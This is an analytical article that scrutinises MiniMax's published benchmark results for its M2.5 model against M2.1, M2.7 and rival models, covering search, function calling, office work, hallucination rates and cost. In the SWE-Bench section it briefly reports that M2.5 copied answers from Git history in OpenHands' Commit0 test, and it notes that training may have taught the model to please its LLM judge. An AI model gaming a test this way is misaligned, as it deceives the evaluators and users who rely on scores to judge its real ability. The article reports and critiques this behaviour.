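No outside group seems to have published a BrowseComp score for M2.5. The closest independent evidence is the information-gathering part of the OpenHands Index, where M2.5 lost some points for leaving out the answer tags. Repeating MiniMax's BrowseComp runs exactly would be difficult because search engines change their results and don't disclose how they rank pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) addresses this by using 830 of the original questions and giving every model the same fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Since M2.5's weights are public, anyone could run it on this version and compare it with rivals that use the same search tool.

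### Wide Search

In Wide Search, an agent has to fill in a table with many ordinary facts from the web, whereas a BrowseComp question has one obscure fact as its answer. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, developed from real users' requests. One task is to find the minimum grades for a master's degree in civil engineering at the eight Ivy League universities and eight leading Australian ones. Another is to list every Taylor Swift concert over 15 years, which takes 533 rows. In a trial with 100 of the tasks, people took 2.3 hours and consulted 44 web pages per task on average.

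Wong and colleagues report three scores, which can differ widely for the same answer. Suppose the university table has 16 rows and four columns, or 64 cells. An agent finds 12 of the universities and fills in their 48 cells, but gives the wrong minimum grade for six of the universities.

- The **success rate** counts only perfect tables, so the agent gets nothing.
- The **row score** counts rows in which every cell is right. The agent has six of these. The score is an F1, which penalises both errors and omissions: 2 × 6 / (12 + 16) ≈ 43%.
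- The **item score** does the same for single cells. The agent has 42 right, so the score is 2 × 42 / (48 + 64) = 75%.

MiniMax did not specify whether its 70.3% is the score for success, rows or items, but it is almost certainly the item score. In 2025, the best systems averaged 5.1% for success, 38.5% for rows and 62.2% for items. If MiniMax had raised the share of perfect tables from 5.1% to 70% within six months, it would surely have mentioned it.

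M2.5 therefore got most of the individual facts right, but its score doesn't measure how many tables a user could accept without corrections. People who worked alone on 20 of the tasks had an item score of 82.4% but completed only 20% of the tables perfectly. MiniMax called M2.5 "industry-leading" on Wide Search, but M2.5 is last of the models scored in the company's May table, 9.1 points behind Opus 4.6.

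The reset rule may have lowered M2.5's score here. In February, MiniMax mentioned the rule only for BrowseComp, but the May report appears to apply it to all three search tests. An agent that starts over on BrowseComp loses mostly dead ends, but an agent that has found 300 of 533 concerts would lose 300 correct rows. M2.5 might do better with a scaffold that saves finished rows to a file.

### RISE

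MiniMax built RISE (Realistic Interactive Search Evaluation) because it believes that search engines are only a small part of professional research and that experts spend most of their time exploring pages dense with information. The questions come from human experts. MiniMax added Playwright-based browser tools to the WebExplorer agent so that it can work with a page directly instead of only asking another model what the page contains. To find a company's past filings, for example, the agent might have to choose a year from a menu, submit a form and go through several pages of results.

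M2.5 scored 50.2%, compared with 68.5% for Opus 4.6. That result is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's claim that M2.5 "excels at expert-level search tasks in real-world settings". The 18.3-point gap is more than twice as large as the one on BrowseComp, probably because M2.5 had been trained on puzzle-like questions and was weaker at operating real websites. M2.7 reached 64.3% a month later, so the weakness was not an inherent limit of a model this size.

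MiniMax deserves some credit for publishing a result on its own test that favours its rivals, which suggests it did not design RISE purely to flatter its model. But it has not released the questions, said how many there are or described the grading, so outsiders can neither repeat the test nor calculate its margin of error. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that M2.5 was behind Opus 4.6, but weak evidence of the size of the gap.

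### Function calling

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can use software functions. In its multi-turn part, a user makes several requests in a row. A traveller might ask for flights to Lisbon on Friday, then ask to book the cheapest one, and then ask to change seats. The model has to pick the right function each time, fill in the right details and keep track of which flight it booked. The multi-turn part doesn't require finding anything on the web, so a good result on it doesn't support MiniMax's claims about search.

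In transcriptions of the February chart, M2.5 scores 76.8 on this part of BFCL, well ahead of Opus 4.6 at 63.3. MiniMax left out other parts, including those that test single function calls and whether the model refrains from calling a function when none of the available ones fits the request. Those parts matter too, because an assistant that remembers a booking perfectly can still cause trouble if it calls a function when it should ask a question.

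A company can make an average model look like a leader by reporting only the part of a test where the model does best. If a test has four equally weighted parts, a model that leads by 13.5 points on one and trails by five on each of the others is slightly behind overall. MiniMax may have chosen the multi-turn part because it is the most relevant to agents, but readers can't tell without the other scores. They also can't tell who ran Opus 4.6 or whether each model received the functions in the format that suits it best.

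Toolathlon gives further reason for caution. MiniMax included it in the December comparison for M2.1, which scored 43.5 and tied with Claude Opus 4.5 for first place. In February, MiniMax named BFCL instead of Toolathlon among the tests for M2.5. Toolathlon replaced BFCL in the May report, where M2.5 scored 38.3, the lowest score in the table and 5.2 points below M2.1's.

MiniMax may have changed how it ran Toolathlon between the December table and the May report, but M2's score rose from 16.7 to about 18.8, so a harder setup is unlikely to explain M2.5's low score. It is also unclear whether MiniMax already had M2.5's score in February. M2.5 scored 8.9 points below Opus 4.6 on the only broad tool-use test for which MiniMax has published results for both models.

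## Excel, deep research and slides: the office claims

M2.5 trailed other models at office work when it came out. In results MiniMax published in May, it scored 12 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on Excel contest problems and 35 points lower on financial modelling. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rated it third among open-weight models at general office tasks. MiniMax's main evidence in February was a 59.0% win rate on its own test, GDPval-MM, but it did not name the judge or the opponents in its announcement. MiniMax gave no score for slides alone.

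GMT8 Press and WaveSpeed AI had praised M2.5 at three kinds of work: Excel, deep research and slides. The published tests cover these unevenly.

| Claim | Tests that bear on it | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | MEWC, Finance Modeling | Fairly good at contest puzzles, weak at financial models, behind Opus 4.6 at both |
| Deep research | BrowseComp, Wide Search, RISE | Good at finding facts but behind Opus 4.6; no test of written reports |
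| Slides | None | No separate evidence |

The scores below come from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*.

| Test | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | M2.5 minus Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEWC v2 | 49.8 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 42.2 | −12.2 |
| Finance Modeling Pro | 33.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 | 75.3 | 35.6 | −35.2 |
| GDPval-AA | 35.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 41.0 | −20.0 |
| MM Claw | 57.6 | 75.4 | 64.2 | 73.6 | 61.8 | −17.8 |

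### Excel contest problems

In the Microsoft Excel World Championship, people race to solve spreadsheet puzzles. Tom's Guide's *Think you're a spreadsheet wizard* (2025) describes three days of live competition in Las Vegas. The MEWC benchmark takes 179 problems from the main and regional contests since 2021. The model has to understand the workbook and use Excel tools to fill in the answers.

In an invented example, a problem might list 200 moves in a board game, explain the rules in a text box and ask for each player's final score. The grader compares the model's cells with the answer key. Because this doesn't depend on a judge's taste, MEWC is the most objective of MiniMax's office tests. But the grader checks only values, so a model that worked out the scores in a separate program and typed them in would get full marks. Its totals would not update if someone corrected a move, whereas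 most office spreadsheets have to keep working after their author has finished with them.

M2.5 scored 74.4% in February. MiniMax most likely gave partial credit for correct cells, so the score doesn't measure how many problems M2.5 solved completely. It can't be the share of problems solved in a single run, because 133 of 179 is 74.3% and 134 is 74.9%. Averages over two or three runs don't round to 74.4% either.

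With 179 problems, the standard error is at most √(0.744 × 0.256 / 179) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points. This maximum assumes all-or-nothing scoring, and partial credit makes the error smaller. The 95% interval is therefore at most about 68% to 81%. Two models with scores near this level could differ by up to nine points by chance, although a problem-by-problem comparison might detect a smaller difference. These figures assume the problems are independent. If many of them share a workbook, a model that misreads it can fail several at once, so the uncertainty is larger.

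LLM Stats ranks M2.5 first on MEWC but lists no other model. MEWC v2 allows a better comparison. MiniMax scored its 100 hard problems over three trials, using rubrics written by experts. The 12.2-point gap between M2.5 and Opus 4.6 is a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap between M2.5 and Sonnet 4.6 is 27.4 points, or more than four standard errors. M2.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 7.6 points, which is only about one standard error.

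The Opus 4.6 score is odd, though. Sonnet 4.6 is Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model, yet it scored 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 here and lower on Finance Modeling Pro and MM Claw. Opus 4.6 may have lost points to a fault in the setup, such as a tool it couldn't use properly, in which case M2.5's real deficit would be larger. The real deficit could instead be smaller if MiniMax picked problems that M2.5 had already failed, since that would lower M2.5's score. MiniMax doesn't explain how it decided which problems were hard.

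MiniMax also trained its models on similar problems. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a method in which an agent carries out a series of basic operations on a workbook, and MiniMax then takes an answer from the result and writes a question to fit it. The tasks include "competition-level" spreadsheet work. To check a solution, MiniMax recalculates the formulas and compares the cells with a correct workbook, which is close to how it graded MEWC. Training on a type of problem is legitimate, but MiniMax doesn't say whether it kept the contest problems themselves out of the training data, and some of them were almost five years old when M2.5 came out.

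### Financial models

Finance Modeling is closer to what an analyst does with Excel. Industry experts wrote most of the problems, which require research as well as calculation. MiniMax scores the work with the experts' rubrics and averages three runs.

An agent might be asked to estimate what a fund would earn by buying a chain of gyms. It would have to find the chain's accounts, forecast its income, set out the loan repayments and calculate the return. Two good financial models could contain different numbers, so an answer key wouldn't work. A rubric might instead give points for a realistic growth rate, for repayments that the forecast income can cover, and for a return that changes when the user enters a different purchase price.

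The only scores MiniMax gave in text are for the May version, Finance Modeling Pro. M2.5 scored 33.8, less than half of Opus 4.6's 69.0 and about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. MiniMax didn't publish the number of problems, but the gap with Opus would exceed two standard errors with as few as 15.

This is a poor result in an area that MiniMax had singled out. In its announcement, the company listed "Excel financial modeling" among M2.5's improvements and said that senior professionals in finance, law and the social sciences had set requirements, given feedback and helped build the training data. If the experts who wrote the rubrics held similar views, M2.5 should have had an advantage over its rivals.

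Vals AI's now archived Excel Modeling Benchmark, an outside test of whether agents can build complex financial models, supports the same conclusion. M2.5's successor, M2.7, scored 28.45% and came 68th, almost level with Kimi K2.5. M2.5 would probably have scored lower, since M2.7 did far better than it on Finance Modeling Pro.

### From GDPval to GDPval-MM

The 59.0% win rate covers a broader range of office work than the Excel scores, but it is harder to interpret. It comes from MiniMax's adaptation of a test that OpenAI created to compare models with human professionals.

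*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Epoch AI counts 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has released 220. Each task asks for something a professional would hand over, such as a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert in the field reads the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human professional.

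MiniMax kept the public tasks and changed nearly everything else. Artificial Analysis made its own adaptation, GDPval-AA.

| | GDPval | GDPval-MM | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | OpenAI | MiniMax | Artificial Analysis |
| Opponent | A human professional | Other models | Other models |
| Judge | Human experts | An LLM judge | An automated pipeline |
| What is judged | The finished work | The finished work and the trajectory | The finished work |
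| Result | Wins, ties and losses | Average win rate | Elo rating |
| M2.5 | – | 59.0% | 1215 |

A win rate above 50% on the original GDPval would mean that experts preferred the model's work to a professional's, while on GDPval-MM it means only that an LLM judge preferred M2.5's work to that of other models. LLM Stats' *GDPval-MM* appears to combine scores from both tests. It ranks M2.5, at 59.0%, below GPT-5.5 at 84.9% and GPT-5.5 Pro at 82.3%, but OpenAI is unlikely to have run MiniMax's internal test. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores probably come from the original GDPval, which compares models with human professionals.

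MiniMax also judges "the professionalism of the agent's trajectory", which changes what counts as good work. Suppose one agent writing a clinic's rota reads every file, writes a plan and reports its progress neatly, but books one nurse for two shifts at once. Another works untidily but produces a correct rota. The clinic's manager would want the correct rota, but a judge that also marks the trajectory might choose the first agent. MiniMax doesn't say how much weight the trajectory gets.

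Judging the process is useful because an agent that reaches the right answer by luck, or deletes a file along the way, is a worse assistant than its result suggests. But a win rate that combines process and result can't show which model produces the better spreadsheet or report.

### What a 59.0% win rate means

The 59.0% is an average win rate over several opponents, so a figure above 50% doesn't show that M2.5 ranked first. For example, if the opponents were the five other models in MiniMax's February chart, M2.5 would average 59.0% with these invented win rates: 85% against M2.1, 70% against Gemini 3 Pro, 55% against GPT-5.2, 45% against Opus 4.5 and 40% against Opus 4.6. It would still trail both Claude models.

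Ties matter even more, because MiniMax did not say how it counted them or how often they occurred. If it counted ties as wins, M2.5 could have lost more comparisons than it won, for example by winning 35%, tying 24% and losing 41%.

Luck is a smaller concern. If MiniMax used all 220 public tasks, the standard error against a single opponent would be about 3.3 points, and 59.0% is nearly three standard errors above an even split. Averaging over several opponents reduces the error somewhat. The judge therefore probably did favour M2.5 over these opponents, at least if ties didn't count as wins.

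The judge may have been wrong to do so, because LLM judges have well-known biases. They can favour whichever answer comes first, which a tester can correct by running each comparison in both orders. They tend to prefer longer and more elaborate answers, and complete trajectories contain a lot of text that could trigger this bias. They also tend to favour writing that resembles their own. Removing the models' names doesn't ensure a blind comparison, because habits of phrasing or tool use may reveal which model produced a trajectory. MiniMax described no checks for any of these biases.

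The training methods in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* raise further doubts:

- MiniMax built its office training data around GDPval. It took a usable subset of the tasks and generated a much larger collection of similar ones. OpenAI had released only 220 tasks, so M2.5 may have practised on the same tasks that GDPval-MM later used to test it.
- When no program could check an answer, MiniMax collected several attempts and chose between them by comparing pairs on both the trajectory and the finished work. GDPval-MM judges the same two things, so training may have taught M2.5 to please this kind of judge.
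- The training examples came from "strong teacher models". If one of these teachers was also the judge, it may have favoured M2.5 for resembling itself.

The paper describes the whole M2 series and doesn't say which data went into M2.5, so none of this is certain. The overlap with GDPval is the most serious of the three problems because it could raise M2.5's score even if the judge made no mistakes.

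MiniMax could answer many of these doubts by having human experts repeat a sample of the comparisons and publishing how often they agreed with the judge. It published no such figure in February or May. Patwardhan and colleagues offer a public automated grading service for GDPval, which would have provided at least an outside assessment. In May, MiniMax reported GDPval-AA instead of GDPval-MM and didn't explain the change.

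MiniMax also cited its own use of the model, saying that M2.5 autonomously completed 30% of the company's tasks, in departments including sales, human resources and finance. MiniMax did not define a task or give any measure of quality, so the figure shows that the company uses M2.5 widely but not that M2.5 does the work better than rival models. The company's own product, MiniMax Agent, loads special instructions for Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, and people who download the model would have to supply their own.

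### Artificial Analysis's ratings

Artificial Analysis published its results the day after the release. In its GDPval-AA test, each model gets a command line and web access and produces work such as presentations and analyses. An automated pipeline compares the models' work and turns these comparisons into Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis's *MiniMax M2.5: Everything You Need to Know* (2026) gives M2.5 a rating of 1215, behind the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

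In March, MiniMax reported a rating of 1495 for M2.7 and said that only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked higher among 45 models. Opus 4.6 was therefore at least 280 points above M2.5's February rating, assuming the ratings had not shifted much in between.

The May report allows a closer estimate of Opus 4.6's Elo rating. It lists GDPval-AA scores of 50.0 for M2.7 and 35.0 for M2.5, which look like Elo ratings on a different scale. If so, the 15-point gap equals 280 Elo points, or about 19 Elo points for each point of score, and Opus 4.6's score of 55.0 corresponds to a rating of about 1590.

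A model rated *d* points above another has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). M2.5 was about 375 points below Opus 4.6, so *d* = −375 and M2.5 would win about one comparison in ten (1/(1 + 10^0.94) ≈ 0.10). Even with the minimum gap of 280 points, it would win only about one in six.

The other two rivals in MiniMax's claim were closer to M2.5. If GPT-5.2 was among the 45 models, its rating in March must have been below M2.7's 1495, so M2.5 would win at least one in six comparisons with it. By the same conversion, M2.5 would win about a third of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a rating of about 1330. Gemini 3 Pro was older and probably rated lower, so M2.5 may have been about level with it.

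GDPval-AA also relies on automated judging, and it uses the same public tasks that MiniMax drew on for training, so M2.5's rating may be too high. But Artificial Analysis had no model of its own to promote and ran all the models in the same environment, so its result is the best available evidence on general office work. The result contradicts The Decoder's report that M2.5 beat Opus 4.6 at office tasks, and agrees with mlabonne, who wrote at the release that MiniMax was "still not Opus 4.6-level".

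### Why the two tests disagree

A model can win most of its comparisons in one test and trail in another only because the opponents differ. A chess player who wins 59% of games at a local club may lose nearly every game at a national championship.

That explanation is probably not enough here. Suppose M2.5's opponents in GDPval-MM were the five other models in the chart. Based on the Elo ratings, M2.5 should win about 69% of its comparisons with M2.1, rated 1079, and 10% of those with Opus 4.6. To average 59%, it would have to win 72% against each of the other three models, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those three would then need ratings of about 1050, lower than M2.1's, which is very unlikely.

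Either MiniMax used a weaker set of opponents than the chart suggests, or the two tests measure different things. They may differ because GDPval-MM also scores the trajectory, or because MiniMax ran it in a custom scaffold that may have suited M2.5 better than its rivals. Counting ties as wins would also raise the average. MiniMax could show which of these matters most by publishing the win rate against each opponent and having the judge compare only the finished work.

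### APEX-Agents and WildClawBench

The Hugging Face page for M2.5 lists two more results that MiniMax did not mention in its announcement. Both are low, and the page does not include competing models' scores for comparison.

M2.5 scored 6.2% on APEX-Agents, which means it completed only about one task in 16. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train and test AI models, built this benchmark from long tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The score is compatible with a 59.0% win rate, because an agent can win a comparison even when neither agent produces, for example, a usable contract review. The 6.2% is therefore more informative for a user who needs finished work.

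M2.5 scored 27.1 overall on WildClawBench, a benchmark from the Chinese research group InternLM. It tests agents on practical tasks in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. M2.5 scored 57.6 on MM Claw, MiniMax's internal benchmark of common OpenClaw tasks. The two scores aren't comparable because the tasks and grading differ. In the May comparison of six models on MM Claw, M2.5 scored lowest, 4.2 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17.8 behind Opus 4.6.

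### Deep research

Deep research usually means an agent investigates a question on the web and writes a report with sources. BrowseComp, Wide Search and RISE mainly test the investigation, and M2.5 trailed Opus 4.6 on all three.

None of these benchmarks shows whether M2.5 can weigh conflicting sources, admit when evidence is thin or write a reliable report. MiniMax trained the model for these skills. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, an LLM judge scored report-style answers on factual accuracy, transparency, handling of uncertainty and disclosure of risks. But MiniMax published no test results for these skills.

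On Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge, M2.5 answered 25% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, a weakness that matters for this kind of work. The 88% must be a share of the questions M2.5 didn't get right, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. M2.5 therefore gave a wrong answer to about 66% of all questions and declined to answer only about 9%. The test's overall index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which gives 25 − 66 = −41, matching the reported score.

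A research agent can look facts up, so it would make fewer errors of this kind than a model that answers from memory. But searches often fail, and a model that rarely declines to answer may then guess. A wrong guess in a BrowseComp run means one question marked wrong, but in a 20-page report it may go unnoticed among many correct statements.

The claim that M2.5 was "industry-leading" at in-depth research therefore lacks support. The evidence shows that it is a capable searcher, especially for an open-weight model, but tends to guess. How well it writes research reports is unknown.

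### Slides

MiniMax gave no score for slides in its February announcement, its March announcement of M2.7 or its May report. The February announcement only mentions PowerPoint among the areas where M2.5 had improved and the file types that MiniMax Agent handles. Some GDPval tasks require presentations, so slides count towards both the GDPval-MM and GDPval-AA results, but neither result separates them from documents and spreadsheets. A model could do well on these tests with excellent spreadsheets and poor slides.

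MiniMax could have produced at least an internal benchmark for slides by running the checks it used to select training examples on new tasks, with M2.5 and its rivals. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes two kinds of training tasks for slides: creating a whole presentation from a source document, and editing an existing one, from a single text box to the entire file. To select good examples, MiniMax checked that the program producing the slides ran without errors, had an agent judge whether the slides met the request, and applied simple layout rules. A visual scorer then turned the slides into images and judged how they looked.

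A visual check matters particularly for M2.5 because it handles only text. It writes the code that lays out a slide but can't look at the result. If a long product name pushes the last paragraph off the page, M2.5 has to work that out from coordinates and font sizes, whereas a model that accepts images can inspect the slide and correct it. Training with a visual scorer may have taught M2.5 to avoid common layout mistakes, but without a test we can't tell how often it still makes them. No published score supported WaveSpeed AI's description of M2.5 as "state-of-the-art" for slides.

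## How much M2.5 improved on M2.1

M2.5 was clearly better than M2.1 at fixing Python bugs and probably better at web search and office work. It gained less than two points on repairing software in other languages and lost almost three on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. Artificial Analysis found a gain of only two points overall, and M2.5 was much more likely than M2.1 to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It finished coding tasks in 27% less time, though faster servers may explain part of that.

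### Scores for M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7

Most of the M2 and M2.1 scores come from MiniMax's model card for M2.1. The M2.5 scores come from its Hugging Face page, and the M2.7 scores from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. M2.1's score for multi-turn function calling (BFCL) is calculated from the 39.4-point gain that mlabonne reported. The last column lists known differences that affect the comparison.

| Test | M2 | M2.1 | M2.5 | M2.7 | M2.1 to M2.5 | What changed |
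|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 69.4 | 74.0 | 80.2 | – | +6.2 | M2 ran in OpenHands, the others in Claude Code |
| SWE-Bench Verified in Droid | 68.1 | 71.3 | 79.7 | – | +8.4 | – |
| Multi-SWE-Bench | 36.2 | 49.4 | 51.3 | 52.7 | +1.9 | – |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 56.5 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 76.5 | +1.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 30.0 | 47.9 | 51.7 | 57.0 | +3.8 | Time limits; M2.7 ran in another scaffold |
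| BrowseComp, with context management | 56.9 | 62.0 | 76.3 | 77.8 | +14.3 | Full resets from M2.5 on |
| BFCL multi-turn | – | 37.4 | 76.8 | – | +39.4 | Method unknown |
| Toolathlon | 16.7 | 43.5 | 38.3 | 46.3 | −5.2 | M2.5's score dates from May |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | – | 1079 | 1215 | 1495 | +136 | Ratings can shift as models join |
| AIME25 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 86.3 | – | +3.3 | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 78.0 | 83.0 | 85.2 | 89.8 | +2.2 | – |
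| SciCode | 36.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 47.0 | +3.4 | M2.5 later scored 43.0 |
| IFBench | 72.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 0 | M2.5 later scored 72.0 |
| AA-LCR | 61.0 | 62.0 | 69.5 | 72.0 | +7.5 | M2.5 later scored 65.0 |
| HLE, without tools | 12.5 | 22.2 | 19.4 | 28.0 | −2.8 | M2.5 later scored 19.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.0 | 88.0 | 80.1 | 81.8 | −7.9 | The May report gives M2.5 85.2 |

The gain on SWE-Bench Verified is 31 of the 500 tasks, or more than two standard errors, and the gain in Droid is larger. M2.5 was therefore almost certainly better than M2.1 at this kind of repair. A third comparison also shows a gain but is weaker evidence. In mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax measured 67.0% for M2.1, and the benchmark's maintainers later measured 75.8% for M2.5. But MiniMax measured 60.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 in the same scaffold and the maintainers measured 70.8%, so the difference between the two setups may be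 larger than the apparent gain.

M2's score is harder to compare with the later ones. According to MiniMax's model card for M2, the 69.4% came from a scaffold based on OpenHands, with a limit of 100 steps per task. MiniMax also removed everything related to Git, so that the agent saw only the code as it stood when the bug was reported. There is no mention of this step in the notes for M2.1 and M2.5. This lack of clarity is unfortunate because M2.5 copied answers from the Git history in OpenHands' Commit0 test.

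MiniMax used these three scores to claim that its models were improving on SWE-Bench Verified much faster than the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The improvement looks real, because the Droid scores also rose by 11.6 points from M2 to M2.5, about as much as the headline scores. But M2 had more room to improve, because it started 7.8 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in MiniMax's launch comparison, and scores above about 84% were hard to reach honestly on this test. mlabonne also wondered whether the M2 series was catching up or pushing the frontier, and this benchmark can only show that it was catching up.

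Most of the progress in other programming languages came one release earlier. M2.1 gained 13.2 points over M2 on Multi-SWE-Bench and 16.0 on SWE-Bench Multilingual. M2.5 then added 1.9 and 1.6 points, each about one standard error or less. MiniMax's praise for M2.5's multilingual coding is therefore fair as a description of how well the model performs, but not of how much it improved on M2.1.

The two largest gains in the table are the least certain. About half of the rise on BrowseComp could come from the switch to full resets. The 39.4-point rise on BFCL is so large that M2.1's starting score is suspect. M2.1 had scored 87.0% on τ²-Bench Telecom, which also tests tool calling over several turns, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 85.0%. A model that good at one such test should not fail most of another unless there was some other problem, such as a function format that M2.1 handled badly. If that was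 the problem, fixing the format could account for much of the gain.

On Toolathlon, however, M2.5 scored 38.3, down from M2.1's 43.5. MiniMax's May report hides this drop by leaving out M2.1. It compares M2, M2.5 and M2.7 on eleven benchmarks, including Toolathlon, and says that scores on all of them improve at each step, which would be false if M2.1 were included.

The two models' scores for building applications can't be compared because they come from different benchmarks. M2.1 averaged 88.6 on VIBE, while M2.5 scored 54.2 on VIBE-Pro, a harder version that MiniMax introduced with M2.5.

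### General reasoning

The last seven rows of the table cover general reasoning and knowledge, where most of the gains are small. The 3.3-point gain on AIME25 amounts to one problem out of 30, and the 2.2-point gain on GPQA-Diamond to about four questions. The gain on long documents (AA-LCR) is 7.5 points, but only 3.0 if we use the score MiniMax gave M2.5 in May.

The drop on HLE is probably real. HLE has roughly 2,500 questions, so the drop is more than two standard errors, and MiniMax's May figure for M2.5 is slightly lower. The model was tested without tools, so it couldn't search the web or run code, and the result depends on its knowledge and reasoning. Training a model heavily on agent tasks can weaken both. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* warns of this risk and says that MiniMax mixed reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at every stage to avoid it. The HLE result may mean that the mixture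 did not fully prevent the problem in M2.5. M2.7, which is the same size, recovered to 28.0.

M2.1's MMLU-Pro score of 88.0 is doubtful, so the bigger loss that M2.5 seems to show on that test may not be real. The score would put M2.1 above GPT-5.2, which scored 87.0 in the same MiniMax table, and well above M2.7. In February, MiniMax left MMLU-Pro, τ²-Bench Telecom and the programming test LiveCodeBench out of M2.5's table, though it had reported all three for M2.1.

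M2.5 also trailed its main rivals, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, on five of the six tests in that February table. The gaps ranged from 1.5 points behind Opus 4.6 on long documents to 17.8 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on HLE. On the sixth, IFBench, M2.5 tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 70.0 and beat Opus 4.6 by 17 points.

### Artificial Analysis's comparison

Artificial Analysis ran both models itself, so its results are the best check on MiniMax's account. On its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, M2.5 scored 42, two points above M2.1. Artificial Analysis called it "an incremental upgrade". Among open-weight models, M2.5 was level with GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, and behind Kimi K2.5 at 47 and GLM-5 at 50.

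M2.5 improved mainly in agent work. It scored 56 on the firm's separate Agentic Index, up from 47, mainly because its rating for office tasks on GDPval-AA was 1215, up from 1079. If agent tests make up a quarter of the Intelligence Index, a nine-point rise on those tests would account for the whole two-point gain.

The May report suggests that M2.5's gain over the original M2 on office tasks was much smaller. It gives M2.5 a GDPval-AA score of 35.0, on a different scale, and its stated improvement from M2 to M2.7 implies that M2 scored 34.0. Either M2.1 was worse at these tasks than M2, or MiniMax took the scores from different versions of the test.

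M2.5 got worse on one measure. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, rose from 67% to 88%. Working back from the published rates and accuracy gives these results for every 100 questions:

| | M2.1 | M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 25 |
| Wrong | 52 | 66 |
| Declined | 26 | 9 |
| Hallucination rate | 52 / (52 + 26) = 67% | 66 / (66 + 9) = 88% |

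About 73% of the answers M2.5 gave were wrong, compared with 70% for M2.1, so its 88% hallucination rate is not the share of its answers that are false. The main change is that M2.5 attempted 17 more questions in every 100 than M2.1, but it got only three more right.

M2 had a rate of 89%, so M2.1 declined to answer more often than M2 did, and M2.5 reversed that change. MiniMax has not explained why. One possible cause is training that rewards correct answers but gives nothing for refusals, since a guess then never scores worse than a refusal. For someone who asks M2.5 for a drug dose or a date and can't check the answer, this change could matter more than two points on the index.

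### Time and tokens per task

MiniMax reported that M2.5 took 22.8 minutes on average for a SWE-Bench Verified task, down from 31.3 minutes for M2.1, and called this 37% faster. The 37% is the increase in speed, since M2.5 gets through 31.3 / 22.8 ≈ 1.37 times as many tasks in an hour. The time per task, which is what a user waiting for a result will notice, fell by (31.3 − 22.8) / 31.3 ≈ 27%.

The number of tokens per task fell much less, by about 5%, from 3.72 million to 3.52 million. If time had fallen in proportion, M2.5 would have needed 29.6 minutes. MiniMax credits the rest of the time saved to capabilities such as parallel tool calling. An agent that needs to read five files can request them all at once, which reduces waiting but saves few tokens. Faster token generation would also save time, though, and MiniMax did not say how fast its servers ran M2.1, so outsiders can't tell how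 much of the saving comes from M2.5 itself.

M2.5 also solved more of the tasks, so its improvement is larger when measured per solved task. Dividing average time per task by the success rate gives 28.4 minutes for M2.5, a third less than the 42.3 minutes for M2.1. Tokens per solved task fell by 13%, from about 5.0 million to 4.4 million.

Artificial Analysis found a similarly small change in token use. M2.5 used about 56 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index and M2.1 about 58 million, which the firm described as no material change. Both used far fewer than GLM-4.7, which matched M2.5's score with about 167 million.

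MiniMax said M2.5 needed about 20% fewer rounds than M2.1 in search tasks. It did not say whether both models used the same context rule. A different rule could greatly change the number of rounds, because full context resets more than tripled the number of steps in StepFun's experiment.

MiniMax also said M2.5 was as fast as Opus 4.6, which took 22.9 minutes per coding task. But MiniMax served M2.5 at 100 tokens per second, which it called nearly twice the rate of other frontier models. If M2.5 generated tokens faster than Opus but took just as long, it probably wrote more tokens or took more steps. Users of the cheaper version, which runs at 50 tokens per second, will probably wait longer.

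### Is M2.5 a tenth of the cost of Opus 4.6?

MiniMax said that M2.5's total cost per SWE-Bench Verified task was 10% of Opus 4.6's, but it did not publish either cost or say how many tokens Opus used. Estimating M2.5's cost from its prices requires splitting the 3.52 million tokens into input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes, because output costs eight times as much as input.

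Nearly all of the tokens must be input. In 22.8 minutes, a model that writes 100 tokens per second can produce at most 22.8 × 60 × 100 = 136,800 tokens, or 4% of the total, unless several copies run at once. The rest comes from rereading, because a model has no memory between steps and the scaffold has to resend the instructions, the files and all earlier steps each time. An agent that takes 80 steps, reading 43,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each, would use 3.44 million input tokens and only 80,000 output tokens.

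The table's cost for M2.5-Lightning, the faster version, is based on the largest possible output. Its cost for Opus 4.6 is based on the prices mlabonne lists and the same number of tokens.

| | M2.5-Lightning | Opus 4.6 | M2.5's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
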